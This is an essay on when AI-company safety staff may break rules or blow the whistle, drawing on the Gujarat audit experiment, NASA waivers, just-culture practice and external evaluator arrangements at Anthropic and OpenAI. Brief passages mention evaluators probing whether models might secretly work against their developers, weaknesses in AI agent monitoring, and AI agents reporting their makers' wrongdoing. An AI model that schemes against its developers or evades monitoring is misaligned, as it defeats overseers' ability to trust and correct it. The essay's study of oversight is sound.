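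Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it isn't clear that their principle would have made history go better, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember such successes better than the failures, and that a wider group might have voted for the leak.

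Neither Petrov nor Ignaz Semmelweis, another example in the reply, resembles someone who secretly skips a test. Semmelweis got doctors to wash their hands, so he was adding a safety procedure. Petrov couldn't be certain he was right, but he faced an immediate danger and openly told his superiors what he thought.

Still, the objection is right that a low success rate doesn't by itself show that people should never deviate. In the worked example, forbidding all deviations would prevent 190 unjustified ones but also 45 justified ones. Allowing them is better if the average justified deviation prevents more than about 4.2 times (190 divided by 45) the harm that the average unjustified one causes. Deviations by a pilot with a fire on board might well meet that threshold, because following the wrong rule could kill everyone and most needless deviations do little damage. The evaluator's deviations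 probably don't meet it, because skipping six days of testing over a rival's launch would rarely prevent a disaster but could allow one.

### Slow dangers and whistleblowing

Safety staff at AI companies often worry about dangers much slower than a fire. They may think a model will cause a disaster in two years, while equally qualified colleagues think it won't. No emergency exception would apply. This is mostly right, because a slow danger leaves time to object in writing, refuse to sign, ask the board or resign. But if the people in charge keep rejecting the warning, staff can try all of these options without reducing the danger.

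Some safety staff go on to blow the whistle. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, count this as pro-social rule breaking, because the whistleblower breaks a duty of secrecy to protect the public. An evaluator who tells a regulator that a test is incomplete gives someone else the chance to check her claim and decide, whereas signing off on the unfinished test takes the decision away from people who think the test is complete.

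As Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes, people often assume that whistleblowing is wrong unless something justifies it. The philosopher Richard De George set out the most influential criteria. He thought that whistleblowing was permissible if it met the first three, and a duty if it met all five:

- The organisation's conduct threatens serious harm to the public.
- The employee has reported the concern to a superior.
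- The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other internal channels, up to the board if possible.
- The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
- The employee has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm, and that this is worth the personal risk.

Michael Davis, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, bases the whistleblower's duty on complicity rather than on preventing harm. He argues that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in what they reveal. His argument fits safety staff well. An evaluator who signed a false form has a stronger duty to correct it than a colleague who only heard about it, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

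*A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) argues that justified whistleblowing requires a proper intention, a matter of public interest, and a disclosure that meets standards such as informativeness. Intention seems to me the least useful of these. It matters more for deciding whether to admire the whistleblower, since a resentful employee with accurate documents can protect the public just as well as a noble one.

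The requirement to try internal channels first is sensible because it gives the organisation a chance to correct a mistake and colleagues a chance to correct the whistleblower. It is too strict if the danger is urgent or if the people who run the channels are the problem. Slavkovik and colleagues allow for urgency in their scheme for AI agents that report wrongdoing by their makers. The scheme would work equally well for people. Reports start with the company's compliance staff and can go on to an independent auditor or a regulator, but an urgent report may skip the first step. Even a sincere report must be coherent and not contradict reliable evidence.

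De George's fourth criterion is hardest to meet when a risk is slow and disputed. Even with documents proving that someone skipped a test, hardly anyone can prove that a model will cause a disaster. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a legal standard that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", since experts disagree about how serious AI risks are and when they might arise. It discusses a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies called for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

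A standard of reasonable belief would protect many people who turn out to be wrong. A regulator could cope even if 81 per cent of warnings were mistaken, like the deviations in the worked example, because a confidential false alarm takes up some of the investigators' time. Publishing is riskier because nobody can take it back, and a single person with access can do it. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

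The evidence a whistleblower needs should therefore depend on who will receive the information and how much damage it could do. A reasonable belief is enough for a confidential report to a regulator. Publishing a dangerous technical detail would need far stronger grounds, if anything could justify it. Most safety warnings don't require such details. (The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed deny sharing anything confidential.) The evaluator can tell a regulator that her company tested a model for four days instead of ten without explaining how the model works.

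## Which forms of oversight reduce unwarranted breaches?

The best evidence on overseeing safety staff comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke and reported to the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the results were unreliable.

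Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that came under a particular class of the audit rules. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

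- A lottery decided which auditor each plant got.
- Auditors earned a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Under the old system plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

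Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these plants emitted more dust and soot than the law allowed. The colleges put the figure at 59 per cent. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with a fifth of the colleges' readings.

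Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so more honest firms joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

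Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was slightly above. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

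The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody rechecks the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business if plants choose who audits them.

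An AI company could copy the rechecks by having a second team rerun a random fifth of its safety tests. An evaluator who cut five tests short would then have a 67 per cent chance of having at least one of them rerun. This would work best for tests with a definite result, because a second team can't check a judgement as easily as it can remeasure the dust in a chimney.

### What happened after the experiment

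3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) describes what Gujarat did with the results. The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012 but needed the court's consent. They got it in 2015, then introduced random assignment and fixed fees. In 2019 they still hadn't introduced the on-site rechecks, and officials looked over the audit reports instead.

No official explained why the auditors' work was not rechecked. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted. By the researchers' reasoning, this omission was serious because an auditor whom nobody rechecks can keep the higher fee and still make up the readings. 3ie helped fund the experiment and presumably wanted to report a complete success, so its account of the omission is fairly credible.

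### Safety authority outside the production line

After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, the investigation board recommended that NASA move control of technical requirements, including the power to waive them, from the managers responsible for schedules and budgets to an independent technical authority funded directly by headquarters. NASA set one up under its chief engineer and later reorganised it into separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs agreement from one of these lines, and unresolved disagreements go to the head of the agency.

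In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" for the next flight of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and he wanted to avoid a rush of flights later. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because the crew could take refuge on the station, and Discovery returned safely.

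The schedule influenced that decision as well, and the safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he knew what his safety staff thought, and he took responsibility for overruling them. Nobody had to reverse a recommendation against launching, as Thiokol's managers did the night before Challenger's launch. If the evaluator in the invented case had the same protection, her company could still launch after four days of testing, but its records would show that the test was incomplete.

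NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the new structure made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about 68 per cent.

An independent safety office also needs the money and skills to run some tests itself. Otherwise, it has to rely on the production engineers' data, as NASA's reviewers did before Challenger.

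### Waivers that expire

A waiver makes an exception visible but can also make it permanent. In 1985 the manager of NASA's booster project formally barred further launches because of damage to the O-rings. He then waived the bar for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that the shuttle had 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

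An exception with no expiry date continues if everyone is too busy to end it. Setting an expiry date means it lapses unless somebody justifies keeping it, ideally with new evidence rather than by citing the last approval.

Suppose the evaluator's company grants a waiver to release the model after four days of testing. The waiver could name the person who approved it, limit the release to fifty supervised customers, and expire six days later. If the evaluator has not finished the test by then, the company must withdraw the model. With this waiver, she no longer has to choose between missing the launch and signing a false form.

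Expiry dates on waivers fail if renewal becomes a formality. A company could require a more senior person to approve each renewal and report the number of renewals to its board. The board would also learn from frequent requests to waive the same rule that either the rule or the launch schedule is unrealistic. The evidence for expiry dates comes from histories like NASA's rather than from experiments, so it is hard to say how many breaches they would prevent.

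### Reporting without punishment

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The FAA, which can punish them, doesn't learn who they are, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was not deliberate.

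That condition means the scheme protects people who make errors but not people who commit breaches. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI companies, which they describe as anonymous and no-fault. If "no-fault" covered deliberate breaches, the evaluator could cut every test short without penalty, as long as she reported herself each time. A better rule would protect anyone who reports a colleague's breach or a dangerous practice, and treat an early report of her own breach as a reason for leniency.

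Safety researchers use the term "just culture" for an organisation where people can admit mistakes without fear but still answer for reckless conduct. In the version by the American engineer David Marx, managers should console someone who made an error, coach someone who took a risk they didn't recognise or believed was justified, and punish someone who consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk. Many rationalised breaches call for coaching. An evaluator who sincerely believes that the last six days of an evaluation never reveal a problem needs someone to explain why that is a bad reason to skip them. If she keeps skipping them after that, she is being reckless.

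James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If everyone would have, punishing one person achieves little. But a breach that everyone would commit is also what normalisation of deviance looks like, so managers should examine how the whole team works and not just excuse the individual.

Staff seem to report more when they are protected. After Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidential and largely penalty-free reporting in 2001, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, according to a 2004 report by an aviation safety network. The increase doesn't show that controllers broke fewer rules. Staff will stop reporting if the manager who wanted a launch decides who was reckless.

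### Pay, promotion and written answers

The bonuses in Gujarat rewarded accuracy, not high pollution readings. A company could likewise reward a safety evaluator for accuracy by paying her more when a second team reruns her tests and gets the same results. A bonus for meeting launch dates would give her a reason to stop testing early, and a bonus for every danger she finds would give her a reason to exaggerate.

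Removing launch bonuses may not be enough. In Schweitzer and colleagues' word-puzzle experiment, students with a target overstated their results even when they earned nothing for meeting it, so a launch date could put pressure on staff who gain no money from it. Many employees of AI companies also own shares, which gain value if the company does well. A safety employee's promotion depends partly on her reputation, which can suffer if she keeps delaying her colleagues' work. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide on her promotion, though that person may still hear mostly from colleagues whose work she delayed.

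Barkett and colleagues also recommend that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to launch. America's nuclear regulator has a similar procedure for its own staff, in which a panel reviews a formal dissent and the employee gets a written decision.

A written answer to a warning makes managers state their reasons before they know how things will turn out. It also helps outsiders tell whether managers misunderstood the warning or decided that the risk was worth taking, which is often unclear from the record on AI laboratories. But the answer has to address the danger. The OpenAI executives who reportedly told staff that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible did answer the emails they received, but as far as the reporting shows, they didn't explain why the monitoring was good enough.

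Having to answer objections in writing may also make people think harder, but Tetlock's simulated trial suggests that they need to know about this requirement in advance. Managers should therefore learn of it before testing starts. Someone who badly wants to launch can still write a persuasive memo, so the person who reads it should gain nothing from the launch.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

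In 2026 AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, METR said it had only piloted informal tests with companies and had no formal access agreements.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly matching what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

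Without the architecture, METR can still investigate how a model behaves, but it may be unable to find out why the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's position is weaker than a bank inspector's because Anthropic chose METR and is letting it in voluntarily, while a bank can't choose its government inspector or refuse entry.

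OpenAI set stricter terms for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. Both had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

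Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much is missing. For its separate investigation of the Hugging Face hack, METR was able to state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces this statement. Every such agreement could include a statement like this as a simple safeguard.

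On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil what it promised in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

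| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | What the evaluator may publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | All readings go to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own assessments, with limited redactions that it can dispute in public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | OpenAI | A broad summary, with redactions they couldn't disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two reports; it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

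Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI and told Apollo that she had stopped a test on day four, Apollo would have to find the test logs or ask her employer to confirm her story before publishing it. This protects the company from false accusations, but it might also discourage her from talking.

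### Audit duties and whistleblower laws

A law can take some of these choices away from companies. It can require audits, as in Illinois's bill SB 315, or establish who is qualified to do them, through a registry like California's. Gujarat had both kinds of rule before the experiment began, and they did not prevent false reporting. The law required audits, and only certified auditors could do them. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Even so, 29 per cent of readings were false. In an AI audit law, it therefore matters who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone rechecks the work.

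California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers at companies that build the most advanced models. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits the evaluator. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or violating SB 53. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, an evaluator at one of them could report a four-day test without showing that the model will cause a disaster.

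Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. However, the law's narrow definition of who is covered excludes contractors and most other staff, who have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people beyond current employees, including contractors and former employees, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They may report to the authorities without trying internal channels first. Going public is protected under stricter conditions, such as an imminent danger or the authorities' failure to act in time.

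These laws mostly help after an employer has retaliated, when the employee may already have lost her job. They make her case easier to win. Under the EU directive, once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it had other reasons. In California, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once she shows that her report contributed to its decision. But neither law settles disputes about what someone was allowed to share, such as the one over the three dismissals at OpenAI. Clear written permission to speak to named evaluators might reassure staff more than a right to sue.

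### Dependence, secrecy and too many rules

Outside evaluators can become dependent on the companies they examine. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it, refuse METR access next time, or stop giving METR free use of its models.

METR has reduced its dependence on the companies it evaluates but not removed it. METR's *Featured Research* says it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and tokens. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need a particular company's goodwill to survive. But it can't do much of its work without access, and a company could withdraw that access after a harsh report. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie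 METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, but this condition doesn't address the risk of losing access.

Examining several companies at once makes a refusal more conspicuous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If only one had refused, people would have asked why. Assigning evaluators at random would go further, but so few organisations can do this work that it might not change much yet. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, which would almost certainly require a law.

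The companies' wish for secrecy is partly legitimate, since giving more people access to a valuable design makes a leak more likely. METR's *Updates* page discloses that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the need to protect designs doesn't justify keeping procedure secret. A reviewer can use the test logs to check whether a ten-day test ran for ten days, without seeing the architecture.

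More oversight may also mean more rules, and more rules mean more workarounds. Barkett and colleagues argue that added rules are unlikely to be enough because organisations can drift towards disaster while following every procedure. In Reason's example of railway shunters, each new prohibition made it harder to do the job without breaking the rules. Similarly, if the evaluator has to fill in six forms to report an unfinished test, she has one more reason to call it finished. Companies should therefore remove rules as well as add them, and a record of waivers would help them see which ones to remove.

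### Catching a breach or changing the reasoning behind it

Random reruns, outside evaluators and whistleblower laws mainly raise the chance that someone will discover a breach. This should deter people who know they are doing wrong, as many of Gujarat's auditors presumably did. It may deter someone like the evaluator less. If she sincerely believes she is making the world safer, she may accept the risk of being caught, or even expect others to agree once they hear her reasons.

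Detection can still weaken an excuse over time. If a second team reruns her shortened tests at full length and finds a fault on day nine, she can no longer tell herself that the last six days of testing never reveal anything.

Random assignment, separate reporting lines and pay that doesn't depend on launches reduce motivated reasoning by giving people less reason to want a particular result. These measures work better against financial and career motives than against commitment to a mission. An evaluator with a fixed salary and an independent boss may still believe that her company has to beat a careless rival.

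Written answers and expiring waivers act on the reasoning itself, because someone has to give fresh reasons to a person who may disagree. A "pre-mortem", which Barkett and colleagues recommend before each release, also acts on the reasoning. Staff imagine that the launch has ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have led there. The evaluator would have to describe how six missing days of testing might have caused it, the possibility her excuse lets her ignore.

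There is much less evidence for these methods than for rechecks. The methods also work poorly when the people involved all share the same mission, because those people will tend to find the same reasons convincing. A company that believes it must win for the world's sake should include at least one person who doubts that belief, and give that person a written answer too.
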